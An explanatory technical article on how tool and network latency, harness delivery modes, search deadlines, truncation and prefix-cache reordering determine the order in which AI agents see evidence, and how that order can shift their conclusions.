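# How tool and network speed sets the order in which AI agents see evidence, and how that order changes their conclusions

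## How an agent receives evidence, and when its order should matter

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a search engine or a company database and reading their results before it acts or answers. Agents often run several calls at once, and the results come back at different times. If the surrounding software passes on each result as soon as it arrives, the model reads the fastest tool's result first, even if another tool is more relevant or reliable. The agent may then reach a conclusion it would not have reached from the same results in another order.

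A small manufacturer might use an agent to choose between two suppliers of ball bearings, A and B. The agent queries three tools. A price API (an interface that other programs can query) returns a result in a fifth of a second. A summary of customer reviews arrives almost as fast because it comes from a result cache, which stores earlier tool outputs so that the software can reuse them instead of calling the tool again. The third tool, a database of factory audits, takes forty seconds and probably provides the best evidence.

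### The loop and the software around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and the software's own instructions. The model either writes a final response or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final response. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

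The software that does all this is the *harness*. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, tools, context management and guardrails as parts of it. The *context* is the text the model can read when it produces its next output. Anthropic's interface keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to resend past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn. The model can't observe the network, so the context shows that the audit took forty seconds or that the review summary is three weeks old only if the harness writes those times into it.

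*Latency* is the time between sending a request and receiving its result. The calls' start times and latencies determine the *arrival order*, the order in which results reach the harness. Here that is price, reviews, audit. The *presentation order* is the order in which the results appear in the model's context, and it can differ from the arrival order. For example, a harness could hold the price and reviews until the audit arrives, then show the audit first. If a harness forwards each result as it arrives, the two orders are the same. In such a set-up, *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) changed some models' choice of provider with delays of well under a second.

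### What Bayes' rule requires

To call a change of conclusion a fault, one needs a standard, and probability theory has one. Suppose the manufacturer starts with no preference, so the odds that A is the better supplier are even, 1 to 1. Each tool result then has a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable that result is if A is better than if B is. Say the audit has a ratio of 4, the reviews a ratio of 1/2 (they speak mildly against A) and the price a ratio of 3. Suppose also that the results are conditionally independent, which means that once you know which supplier is better, one result tells you nothing more about the others. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior odds by each ratio in turn:

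1 × 4 × 1/2 × 3 = 6

The odds are 6 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. The agent could read the three results in six different orders.

| Reading order | Belief in A after one result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, reviews, audit | 75% | 60% | 86% |
| Price, audit, reviews | 75% | 92% | 86% |
| Reviews, price, audit | 33% | 60% | 86% |
| Reviews, audit, price | 33% | 67% | 86% |
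| Audit, price, reviews | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| Audit, reviews, price | 80% | 67% | 86% |

The agent's beliefs along the way depend heavily on the order of the results, so an agent that stopped after one result could favour either supplier. Once it has all the results, it reaches the same conclusion regardless, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

The result also holds when the sources aren't independent, though the arithmetic is less simple. Suppose the review site merely copies the auditors' grade. The agent should then give the full ratio of 4 to whichever source it reads first and a ratio of 1 to the other, which adds no information. An agent that counts both in full makes a serious error, getting 16 instead of 4, but the error is the same in either order.

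Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, proves the general case and illustrates it with a bird survey. The prior covers four species and assigns 25% to robins and 33% to crows. Updating on one year's count raises both to 39%, and updating on a second year's count then moves robins to 34% and crows to 51%. Applying the second year's count first gives the same final figures, even though the counts have an obvious chronological order.

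The proof covers only updating by Bayes' rule. Jacobs points to Jeffrey's rule, a method for uncertain evidence, under which the order of updates can change the result. Under that rule, the evidence arrives as a new probability for some proposition, and the reasoner adopts it. An agent could easily do this by mistake. Suppose one credit service puts supplier A's chance of staying solvent at 70% and another puts it at 40%. An agent that takes each figure as its new belief will end with whichever it read last. To get an answer that does not depend on order, the agent has to treat the two scores as evidence and estimate how much more often each service gives such a score to firms that survive than to firms that fail.

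If the evidence stays the same and only its order changes, the agent's final judgment should not change. An *order effect* is any change in the judgment caused by reordering alone. Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so one flipped answer is weak evidence of an order effect, and the test has to compare how often the agent picks A under each order. *Primacy* is extra weight on the earliest evidence, and *recency* is extra weight on the latest.

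A judgment can meet this standard and still be wrong. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people revised their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Such caution need not depend on order. For example, an agent that took the square root of every likelihood ratio would finish at 71% instead of 86% in all six rows of the table. A machine can also meet the standard. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares language models with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown curve from a few points. The Gaussian process reaches the same final state from a fixed set of observations in any order, whereas the language models could reach different final states.

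### When order should matter

The standard applies to fixed evidence about a fixed question, and a lot of what agents do falls outside that.

The clearest exception is a newer reading that replaces an older one. If supplier A quotes €4.10 at nine o'clock and €4.60 at five past, the agent should use €4.60, not average the two. Some harnesses leave this to the model. When the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex keeps the old message in place and appends a new one, according to Bolin, so the model has both in its context and must treat the later one as current. A model that ignored order would fail here. But the agent should judge which reading is newer by when it was taken, and arrival order is an unreliable guide to that. A slow server may deliver the nine o'clock quote last, and an agent that trusts the last item it reads will then use the wrong price.

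Order also matters when one call depends on another. The audit database may need a company registration number that only the price API returns. The agent then has to get the price first, no matter how fast the audit database is.

In the third case, the agent must decide before all the evidence is in. Suppose the manufacturer must order by noon and the audit has not come back. Price and reviews alone give odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% for A, which is the right belief given that evidence. If the reviews had been late instead, the agent would have put A at 92%. Timing has changed the conclusion without any error of reasoning. The agent can still make an error about whether to wait. An audit with a likelihood ratio below 2/3 would change the choice to B, so the value of waiting depends on how likely such an audit is and how much the wrong supplier would cost.

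### Four routes from speed to conclusion

"The conclusion depends on timing" can therefore mean several things, and they need different remedies.

A fast result may come first in the context, and the model may give it more or less weight for that reason, even though the context contains the same three results, word for word, in any order. This is the only route that produces an order effect in the strict sense, and the only one to which the Bayesian standard applies without modification.

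A fast result may also steer what the agent looks up next. If the price comes back first and A is cheap, the agent might check A's delivery times and never check B's. It would then hold different evidence from an agent that read the audit first, even if it weighed that evidence well. In the comparisons Xiao and Yu (2026) report in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, the first document mattered more when agents had to search and choose what to open than when they had all the evidence in full from the start. This is a reason to treat the effect on later searches separately from the effect of position alone.

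Evidence that arrives quickly can also be out of date. The review summary is fast because somebody stored it earlier. If the summary is three weeks old and supplier A recalled a batch of bearings last week, the summary may have been accurate when it was stored, but it leaves out the recall, and moving it to another place in the context would not help.

Finally, a result may be missing because it was too slow. Harnesses commonly limit calls. The shell tool in Codex has a timeout setting, and Xiao and Yu's test harness forces a final answer once the agent has used up a fixed number of calls. In the supplier example, a thirty-second limit would cut out the audit every time, so the manufacturer would unintentionally be buying on price and old reviews. A missing result can also be informative. If audits load slowly because the supplier has many complaints on file, an agent that treats a timeout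 as neutral will lean towards the suppliers it should avoid.

A single result can affect the agent in more than one of these ways. For example, a cached summary may arrive first, be out of date, and lead the agent to investigate the wrong supplier.

### Hogarth and Einhorn's model of people

Psychologists studied order effects in people long before anyone built such agents. The best-known account is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, a person's current belief serves as an anchor, which the person adjusts as evidence comes in. The most important factor is whether the person makes a judgment after each item or a single judgment at the end of the sequence.

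For step-by-step judgments, the model represents belief as a number from 0 to 1 and gives each item of evidence a strength, also from 0 to 1. Supporting evidence raises the belief by the item's strength times the difference between 1 and the current belief, and opposing evidence lowers it by the item's strength times the current belief. (The full model also has two constants for a person's sensitivity to supporting and opposing evidence; both are 1 here.) The stronger the belief, the more opposing evidence lowers it and the less supporting evidence raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

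A person's belief in a supplier starts at 0.5, and the evidence is a good price and bad reviews, each of strength 0.6. If the price comes first, belief rises to 0.8, and the reviews then lower it by 0.6 × 0.8, to 0.32. If the reviews come first, belief falls to 0.2, and the price then raises it by 0.6 × 0.8, to 0.68. The person ends up against the supplier in the first case and in favour in the second, so the item seen last decides the outcome both times.

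This recency effect disappears when all the evidence points the same way. Two favourable items of strength 0.6 and 0.3 lead to a belief of 0.86 in either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) examined this prediction in financial auditors, who collect evidence piece by piece. The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency with conflicting evidence, and a stronger effect when the conflicting items differed more in value. Training in the task did not remove it.

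When people judge only once, at the end, they instead anchor on an early impression and make a single adjustment for everything that follows. For short, simple series, the model predicts primacy. With complex material, people tend to work item by item even when nobody asks for a judgment until the end, and recency returns. The response format does not determine how people process the evidence. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, a study of risky choices, raises the possibility that its participants switched between the two ways of processing within one task.

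Not everyone behaves as the model predicts. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) showed people four signals one at a time and asked for a probability after each. Only a quarter to a third of them showed order dependence. In that minority, final beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the one conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model can only supply hypotheses about agents. It suggests testing them with conflicting evidence, since evidence that agrees may hide the effect of order. It also suggests that *asynchronous delivery*, where the language model sees each result as it becomes available and goes on working, may favour recency, while *batched delivery*, where the harness holds the results and shows them together, may favour primacy. But the parallel is loose, because Hogarth and Einhorn's step-by-step judge carries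 forward a single number, while an agent like Codex gets its earlier tool results back in full at the next step, along with any provisional verdict it has already written. Language models also don't all err in the same direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at four positions among neutral padding and found that putting it first moved some models further and others less.

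## Tracing how tool calls are run and their results delivered

The harness determines whether a tool's speed can affect what the model reads, so a developer can test for this without studying the model. The developer can replace the model with a script that always requests the same three calls, and replace the tools with stubs that return fixed text after a set delay. In the supplier example, the developer would run the harness once with a fast price and a slow audit, then again with the delays swapped, and save every prompt it sends. Keeping the delays below the harness's time limits prevents timeouts from confusing the test. If the two sets of prompts match, the tools' relative speed did not affect the context. If they differ, comparing them will show whether the results changed places or some arrived too late for the first prompt after the calls.

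In a live system, the harness should record four timestamps for each call: when the model requested it, when the harness started it, when the result came back, and when the harness first sent a prompt containing that result. The developer also needs the prompts themselves, because one prompt can contain several results.

### One call at a time

In the simplest mode, the model gets each result before it requests the next call, so results appear in the order it requested them. A slow audit delays the agent but doesn't change where the audit's result appears in the context.

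Developers can limit the model to one tool call per response by setting `disable_parallel_tool_use` to true in Anthropic's interface or `parallel_tool_calls` to false in OpenAI's.

Many agents make one tool call at a time most of the time anyway. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of 43 developers' everyday work with two coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The median model response that led to a further step requested a single tool call, and the average was 1.2 calls per step. *SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 15–25% of the tool calls in a research-question benchmark and a software-repair benchmark could run in parallel with the call before. An agent that queries three sources at once, like the one choosing a supplier, is more exposed to the effects of tool speed than these averages suggest.

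### Parallel calls returned together

When a model requests several calls in one response, Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* lets the developer choose whether the harness runs them at the same time, one after another, or in some mixture. For tools that operate a computer or a browser, however, the harness must run the calls in the order listed and stop at the first failure. In every case, the harness must send one result for each call, all in the next user message and ahead of any other text. Each result carries the identifier of the call it answers, and if the harness skips a call, it must send an error result instead. Anthropic warns that sending each result in a separate message makes the model less likely to request parallel calls later.

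Under these rules, the model gets the price and the audit from the same batch together, once the slowest call finishes, so it can't think about the price before it receives the audit. But the rules don't fix the order of the results within the message, so a harness can still put the fastest one first.

OpenAI's *Function calling* also matches each output to its call by an identifier and specifies no order for the outputs. Its sample code runs the calls one by one in the order the model listed them, but only as an example. In *Concurrency without Model Changes*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) criticise this sort of ambiguity. They say some providers encourage developers to run calls at the same time without explaining what happens when calls conflict, and others only imply a serial order through their examples.

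A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Should parallel function calling results be returned in the same order* says that outputs can come back in any order within the same request, because the interface restores the call order before the model reads them. If so, returning results out of order would do no harm. OpenAI's guide doesn't confirm this, so a harness should sort the results into call order itself.

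In Python, the difference can be a couple of lines. Here `execute` runs one call and returns its result with the identifier attached.

```python
# Call order
results = await asyncio.gather(*(execute(c) for c in calls))

# Completion order
results = []
for task in asyncio.as_completed([execute(c) for c in calls]):
    results.append(await task)
```

Both versions run the calls at the same time and take equally long. `gather` returns the results in the order of the calls, however long each one took. `as_completed` yields each result when it is ready, so the second list starts with the fastest tool's result.

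Searching the code for `gather` isn't enough to settle the matter, because this version uses it and still produces completion order:

```python
results = []
async def run(call):
    results.append(await execute(call))
await asyncio.gather(*(run(c) for c in calls))
```

Each call adds its result to a shared list as soon as it finishes, and the code ignores the ordered list that `gather` returns. When a call fails, `gather` by default raises the first error without waiting for the other calls. A harness that catches and reports only that error drops results that had already arrived, and if two calls fail, the model receives only the earlier error. Setting `return_exceptions=True` keeps every result and error in call order. The test with swapped delays detects the shared-list problem, and a variant in which two stubs fail detects the lost results.

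### Timing effects that the message history hides

A message list can hide a timing effect even when it is in perfect call order. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) demonstrated this with ToolNode, the standard component for running tool calls in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. ToolNode starts all the calls of a turn together and collects the results with `gather`.

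Khan gave models a task with five steps that have to happen in order: create a database, update its structure, load reference data, build a search index, and open the system to live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested tool calls for several steps at once in all 30 of its turns, and Llama 3.2 did so in 3 of 30. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did in 60 turns. In all 33 batched turns, the message list showed the results in call order. But in 24 of them, the tools' effects happened in a different order, because each took effect when its call finished. In some runs, the harness sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

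Latency caused the reordering, which disappeared when Khan gave every tool the same latency and also when the harness waited for each call to finish before starting the next. The tools and their delays were simulated, so the 24 out of 33 doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. The experiment does show that the fault exists in a released framework and that nobody could find it by reading the conversation.

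This is less of a risk for an agent that only reads data. The supplier agent would be at risk if one call refreshed supplier A's record while another read it. The two results would always appear in the same order, but the read would return the old record or the new one depending on which call was faster.

A separate experiment by Khan gives some idea of how much such a difference matters. Khan held an agent's context fixed except for one shared value, which was either out of date or current. When the agent had to assign one of three priority levels, its decision changed in 150 of 200 cases, mostly when the two values lay on opposite sides of a decision boundary. The effect also depended heavily on the agent's role. A reviewer assessing a shared document changed its verdict in all 43 cases, while an editor that wrote its own text regardless of what it had read did so in none of 100. Detecting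 this sort of effect in a live system requires a log of start and finish times for every call, and tools that record which version of the data they read.

### Results that arrive while the model works

In the modes described so far, the model waits for its results. Voice agents often can't wait, because the user would hear silence. In Google's Gemini Live, an interface for spoken conversation, function calls run in the background by default while the model keeps talking and listening. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* advises developers to send slow calls, such as a flight search, to a background worker, and says the main loop can safely wait for fast ones, such as a weather lookup. A harness that follows this advice will usually deliver the fast tool's result first.

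The developer can attach one of three policies to each result:

- `SILENT` adds the result to the context, but the model doesn't respond to it. If the user later asks about the matter, the model can use it.
- `WHEN_IDLE` makes the model wait for a pause in the conversation before it responds.
- `INTERRUPT` makes the model respond at once. In Google Cloud's example, a user has just asked for the time in New York when a flight booking comes through. The model announces the booking and never answers the question.

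These policies control when the model speaks about a result, but none of them holds back an early result until a more important one is ready. Suppose the manufacturer asks a voice agent which supplier looks better while the audit is still running. The model can answer from the price and the reviews before the audit arrives. `SILENT` would be a bad choice for the audit, since the model might never correct its answer. Google Cloud also warns that the model occasionally talks about a `SILENT` result anyway and may repeat a call whose result is still pending.

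Some developers want the old behaviour back. In the OpenAI forum thread *Disabling asynchronous tool calling with gpt-realtime*, tmtcam-042 asked how to make the speech model ignore further input until a tool call returns. The respondent suggested muting the microphone.

Text agents can also work ahead of their tools. The usual protocol stands in the way, since each call needs a result straight after it in the conversation. AsyncFC, the system that Feng and colleagues built, gets around this by returning a *future*, a placeholder for a value that isn't ready yet. In the supplier example, it would work like this:

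1. The model requests the audit. The harness starts the call and immediately returns a placeholder, say `future_1`.
2. The model goes on and requests the price, for which it gets `future_2`. It can also pass a placeholder to another tool as an input, and that tool then waits for the real value.
3. When a call finishes, the harness keeps the value until the model's current turn ends. It then inserts a user message stating that, for example, `future_2` is €4.10.
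4. If the model can't continue without a value, it calls a special function, `await_future`, and waits.

By default, AsyncFC runs functions one after another in the order the model requested them, so the price would have to wait for the audit. If the developer declares which data each function reads and writes, functions that don't conflict will run at the same time. The price would then enter the context first.

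Feng and colleagues write that running conflicting calls in order makes the resulting context deterministic, given the order of the model's calls. This holds for what each function returns, but the turn at which a value appears still depends on how soon the function finishes. The model may write several more requests, or a provisional verdict, before the audit arrives. Timing matters more directly in an optional feature, where the harness starts several continuations from different points at which results could enter and keeps the first one to do something other than wait.

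AsyncFC made agents 1.26 times as fast on web-search tasks and 1.4 times as fast on software repairs, with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that models can work with placeholders, but weaker evidence that timing doesn't change their answers, because average accuracy would stay the same if timing made some answers worse and as many others better.

Models do less well when they must track the delays themselves. In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models two or three unrelated tasks at once. After each call, the model received a message that the result was not available yet, and it could wait or switch to another task. Results could come back out of order. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed only 38% of these combined tasks, although it scored 96 out of 100 on choosing the right functions. A typical mistake was to continue with a task before the result it depended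 on had arrived. Other models neglected one of the tasks or mixed up their tools. All 19 models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. These are also failures to coordinate work, a different problem from giving a result too much weight because it came first.

### Subagents and generated programs

An agent can also delegate work to *subagents*, separate model loops that each handle part of a task and report back. In Claude Code, foreground subagents block the main conversation until they finish, while background subagents run as it continues. Subagents have run in the background by default since version 2.1.198, and a setting can force this even when the main agent needs the result right away. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a background subagent's results appear automatically when it finishes. If three subagents investigate supplier A at the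 same time, the main agent will therefore tend to read the quickest one's report first, and that subagent may well have checked the least.

Tool calls can also delay the user's messages. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a message sent while the agent was working reached the model with the next tool result. A correction such as "ignore the old price list" could therefore fail to reach the model until a slow call finished.

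A harness can let the main agent keep working and still control the order in which reports reach it. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a test system that holds finished reports in a queue and adds at most one new report to each prompt. If the second subagent finishes before the first, the harness can hold the second report until the main agent has read the first. Reports can also become outdated. In one of the paper's examples, a subagent reports that all tests pass, and another subagent then changes the code. This makes the first report outdated, but no message marks it as such.

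OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* can keep intermediate results out of the model's context. The model writes a short JavaScript program that calls the tools, combines their results and returns only a summary. The example program fetches stock and demand figures together with `Promise.all`, which keeps results in call order, as Python's `gather` does. But the model writes a new program each time and may not choose `Promise.all`. A program that used `Promise.race` would continue with whichever result came first, and the slower one might never influence the answer. The response includes the program's code, so the harness can log it and check which function the model used. OpenAI recommends ordinary tool calls when each result should influence the model's next decision.

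### How long tools take

The tools that agents use in practice vary widely in speed. Bai and colleagues measured tool latencies on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching and reading web pages. The median call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took at least 70 seconds, about 59 times the median. Waiting for tools took up 37% of the total running time on BrowseComp and 19% on GAIA, a benchmark that uses real web search.

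Coding agents have a similar pattern. Across roughly 430,000 tool calls, Zhu and colleagues found a median latency of 0.3 seconds, a 90th percentile of 13.6 seconds and a 99th percentile of 3.6 minutes. The type of tool explains part of the spread, since reading a file is usually quick and running a subagent can take minutes. But calls to Claude Code's shell command tool alone ranged from milliseconds to minutes, with a median below one second. A developer therefore can't use the tools' typical speeds to predict the order in which results will arrive.

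Some delays come from outside the tool. For about 253,000 Codex calls, the logs recorded both how long the tool ran and how long the result took to come back. The difference between the two times had a median of 0.13 seconds but reached 10 seconds at the 99th percentile. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some commands were waiting for approval. If so, a user who is slow to approve a command can cause its result to arrive after the others.

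### How often the faster source comes first

Suppose the supplier agent checks whether A is in financial trouble. It starts a news search and a search of court records at the same moment, and the harness forwards each result as it arrives. The news search takes 0.4 seconds on average and the court search 2 seconds. Suppose also that both latencies follow an exponential distribution, a simple model in which a call that is still running is equally likely to finish in the next instant no matter how long it has been running. The chance that the news arrives first is then the court search's average divided by the sum of the two averages:

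2 / (0.4 + 2) = 83%

Now suppose that the two sources contradict each other, and that the agent follows a given source 60% of the time if it reads it first and 40% of the time if it reads it second. (These two figures are invented for the example.) The share of conflicts that the news search wins is:

0.83 × 60% + 0.17 × 40% = 57%

This calculation does not take accuracy into account. If the court records are right in 70% of the conflicts and the news in 30%, the agent reaches the right answer 47% of the time. That would rise to 50% if the harness chose the order at random, and to 54% if it always put the court records first.

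Timing affects the agent's answers in two ways. It causes random variation, because the same question can get different answers on different days when results arrive in a different order. It also biases the agent towards the faster source over many questions. The two effects respond differently when the average latencies change.

| Average latency of news and court searches | News arrives first | Agent follows the news | Two runs differ in order |
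|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s and 1 s | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 s and 2 s | 83% | 57% | 28% |
| 0.2 s and 40 s | 99.5% | 60% | 1% |

When the sources are equally fast, their order changes constantly, but neither benefits. When their speeds are very unequal, the order almost never changes and the bias is greatest. Someone who tests the agent by asking the same question twenty times would notice the variation in the first row but could easily miss the bias in the last. Averaging over many runs removes the variation but leaves the bias, so testers have to change the order deliberately to see it.

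Starting times matter as much as latencies. A model writes its requests one after another, and some harnesses start each call as soon as its request is complete. If the court search gets a one-second head start, the chance that the news arrives first drops from 83% to about 51%, which removes most of the bias. The order in which the model writes its requests can therefore partly cancel the effect of speed or add to it.

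Real latencies don't follow an exponential distribution. An exponential distribution with a median of 1.19 seconds would have a 95th percentile of about 5 seconds, far below the 70 seconds Bai and colleagues measured. Two calls can also slow down together, for instance when they share a network connection. For a real agent, it is better to skip the formula and use the harness's logs to count how often each source arrived first in turns where the agent called both.

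## Tracing the effects of caches, deadlines and fast providers

The harness's logs show which tool answered first, but a single tool call can also query several sources that respond at different speeds. Suppose the supplier agent looks up supplier A with one tool, `search_records`, which searches three indexes (news, customer reviews and factory audits) and returns a single list of documents. The harness logs one call with one latency, so the log doesn't show that the audit index was slow.

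### Following a query through the pipeline

A search tool like this typically works in five steps, and speed can matter at each one. The tool sends the query to all its sources at once, which engineers call *fan-out*. It merges the results into one list. A *reranker*, a model that scores each document's relevance to the query, then sorts the list. The tool cuts the list to a maximum length, and the harness writes what remains into the prompt.

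| Step | What speed can change | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | A slow source misses the deadline, or a cached copy returns at once but is old | Start and finish times, age of cached copies, missing sources |
| Merging | Documents follow the order in which the sources answered | The merged list |
| Reranking | Late documents never reach the reranker | The list before and after |
| Truncation | Documents near the front survive | The documents that the tool cut |
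| Prompt construction | The harness moves documents so that the server can reuse stored computation | The final prompt |

A reranker that scores every document removes most of the effect of arrival order. Some of the effect can remain among documents with equal scores, since many sorting functions, including Python's, leave ties in the order they came in. The reranker also can't score a document it never receives, so if the tool saves time by reranking only the first fifty documents to arrive, an audit that arrives late may be left out.

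To find the step responsible, a developer can delay one index at a time, save the list of document identifiers after each step, and compare the runs. If the merged lists differ but the reranked lists match, the reranker has removed the difference. If an audit is missing from the merged list, the problem is in the fan-out, and better sorting won't fix it.

### Sources that miss the deadline

Web search engines had this problem long before agents did. In *The Tail at Scale*, Dean and Barroso (2013) pointed out that even rare slowdowns affect a significant share of requests in a large system, and that engineers can't realistically remove every cause. If each machine is slow once in a hundred requests, a query that needs answers from 100 machines will be delayed by at least one of them 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). According to Dean and Barroso, Google's search page was already updating its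 results within a few tens of milliseconds as the user typed, so it had little time to wait for slow machines.

The usual solution is a deadline. *TimeTrader* (2015) describes a design in which many "leaf" servers each hold part of the index, and "parent" servers collect their replies until the deadline and drop any that come later. *The Tail at Scale* (2015), a blog summary of Dean and Barroso's article of the same name, lists a related technique in which the system returns a slightly incomplete result once enough servers have answered.

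Dropping replies makes the results worse. *Tail-Tolerant Distributed Search* (2017) notes that relevant documents may be missing from the results when a server is down, overloaded or cut off by network trouble. The loss also grows with traffic. Under heavy load, a large proportion of servers can miss the deadline, which *AccuracyTrader* (2016) warns can cause large losses of accuracy.

Web search can often tolerate a server missing the deadline because hashing spreads pages across servers more or less at random, so the missing results are a random slice of the whole index. An agent's sources, however, usually differ in kind. If all the audits sit in one slow index, the deadline removes every audit but no reviews.

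*Tail-Tolerant Distributed Search* assumes that every server misses the deadline independently and with the same probability. If each of the manufacturer's three indexes missed 2% of deadlines, about 6% of searches would lack at least one source, but no source would be missing more often than the others. An audit index that is always too slow, by contrast, would be missing from every search.

The model may have no way to notice that search results are incomplete. Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, waits for complete results by default, according to its maker, Elastic. If a developer sets a timeout, each *shard* (a part of the index) contributes only the hits it has collected by then. When shards time out or fail, Elasticsearch also returns partial results rather than an error, unless the developer sets `allow_partial_search_results` to false.

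OpenSearch's *Error Log* (2025) shows what a partial result from a similar program looks like. The search took 30,005 milliseconds, just over the limit, and nine of ten shards succeeded. The response contains the hits in their usual place. Only a `timed_out` field and the shard counts, both outside the list of hits, show that anything is missing. A typical wrapper might pass on just the documents:

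```python
return [hit["_source"] for hit in response["hits"]["hits"]]
```

This line discards both warnings, so the model can't tell whether the audits contain nothing about supplier A or the audit index did not respond. Anthropic's rule that a harness must send an error for any call it skips doesn't help here, because the call succeeded. Unless the wrapper marks the source as missing, the agent may take the lack of results as a good sign about supplier A.

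### Truncation that keeps whatever came first

Even when every document arrives in time, the order of arrival can determine how much of each one reaches the model. Suppose `search_records` can return at most 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the news takes up 1,500, the reviews 6,000 and the audits 4,000. The tool joins the results as they arrive and cuts off whatever exceeds the limit. If the news and reviews arrive first, they fill 7,500 tokens, and the model gets only the first 500 tokens of the audits, perhaps a title page and a table of contents. If the audits arrive first and the news second, the model gets both in full but loses most of the reviews.

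*Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined session logs from software that connects coding agents to outside services, looking for cases where an agent asked for the rest of a long response. In 28% of the calls that fetched proposed code changes, the response exceeded 8,000 tokens. The agents could request the next part, but none did, and they continued with what they had. This finding of zero did not carry over to two independent sets of logs, so it may not hold for other agents.

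File searches in these logs returned paths in the order the search program walked through the folders, which has as little to do with relevance as arrival order does. On 500 software-repair tasks, the file the agent needed came first in the results 24% of the time. Sorting by keyword overlap with the task raised this to 35%.

The better order did not help the models. Petrova and colleagues gave five models lists of files from 100 tasks and asked each model to name the file most likely to contain the relevant code. Every list contained the right file. Keyword sorting raised the share of lists with that file at the top from 50% to at least 70%, but accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +2.2 percentage points, and no model's change was statistically significant. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the file's presence in the list matters but its rank does not.

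The experiment supports the conclusion about rank better than the one about inclusion, because even the smallest limit left room for at least ten paths. Inclusion hardly needs an experiment, though, since a model can't use an audit it never received. The result doesn't rule out order effects when sources conflict, because picking one file from a list of short paths is much easier than weighing an audit against reviews that contradict it. It does suggest that developers should check what the tool cut before they check how it sorted the rest.

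### Prefix caches and recently used documents

The last step, building the prompt, can also reorder documents, in this case to speed up the server's processing of the prompt. Before a language model writes its first word, the server has to process the whole prompt, computing values for each token that depend on all the tokens before it. A *prefix cache* stores these values. When a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored values up to the first difference and recomputes everything after it.

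The server may therefore be able to reuse almost none of its work when two prompts contain the same five documents in different orders. If the first document differs, the server can't reuse its work on any of them, even if the other four are identical. To save time, a harness can start the new prompt with the documents that began a recent one, in the same order.

Tan, Gu and Li (2026), in *CacheWeaver*, do this with a small program that sits between the search and the model. It keeps a tree of the document sequences it has recently served, in which each path from the root is one sequence. For a new query, it works as follows:

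1. Start at the root of the tree, with the retrieved documents in order of relevance.
2. Take the first remaining document that continues a cached path from the current point, add it to the prompt, and move to that point in the tree.
3. Repeat until no remaining document continues the path.
4. Add the leftover documents in order of relevance.

In Tan and colleagues' example, the search returns documents A, B, C, F and D, and the tree contains the cached path A, B, C, D. The program reorders the documents to A, B, C, D, F to match this path, so the server can reuse its work on four documents. In the original order it could have reused only the first three, because F comes before D.

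The change here is small because F was only fourth in relevance. If the search had ranked F first and returned F, A, B, C, D, the program would still produce A, B, C, D, F, because no cached path starts with F. If F were the factory audit, the agent would then read the most relevant document last, only because recent queries hadn't used it.

The method is greedy, meaning it takes the first available step and never goes back to look for a better path. The program still achieved 97.5% of the time saving that Tan and colleagues got by searching all 120 possible orders of five documents.

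On two test machines, CacheWeaver cut the median time to the first token by 20% (from 72.5 to 57.9 milliseconds) and 33% (from 59.6 to 40.1), compared with prefix caching with documents in relevance order. The slowest 5% of requests got no faster, since many of them had nothing to reuse. The test queries were artificial and came in bursts that shared many documents. Sorting documents by name did worse than relevance order, with medians of 108.0 and 81.2 milliseconds, even though it always puts the same set in the same order. A fixed order helps the cache only if the same documents keep appearing at the front.

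Tan and colleagues also checked whether the new order changed answer quality. The model scored 100% under both orders on simple questions whose answers appear in a document. On questions that require two documents, it gave exactly the right answer 67.5% of the time under both orders, and 62.5% under both in a version labelled "reversed".

These checks only compare average scores on short factual questions, with no sources that contradict each other. Two public datasets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, could not test the effect of reordering. Their questions almost never shared documents, so CacheWeaver had nothing to reuse and left the prompts unchanged. CacheWeaver was 14% faster on a third dataset, NQ-Open, but that dataset came without the passages needed to check answers. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence "does not prove that evidence order never matters".

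*ContextPilot* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reorders documents to match the cache, but it adds a short note to the prompt giving their original order of relevance. It also replaces each document that appeared earlier in the conversation with a pointer to the earlier copy.

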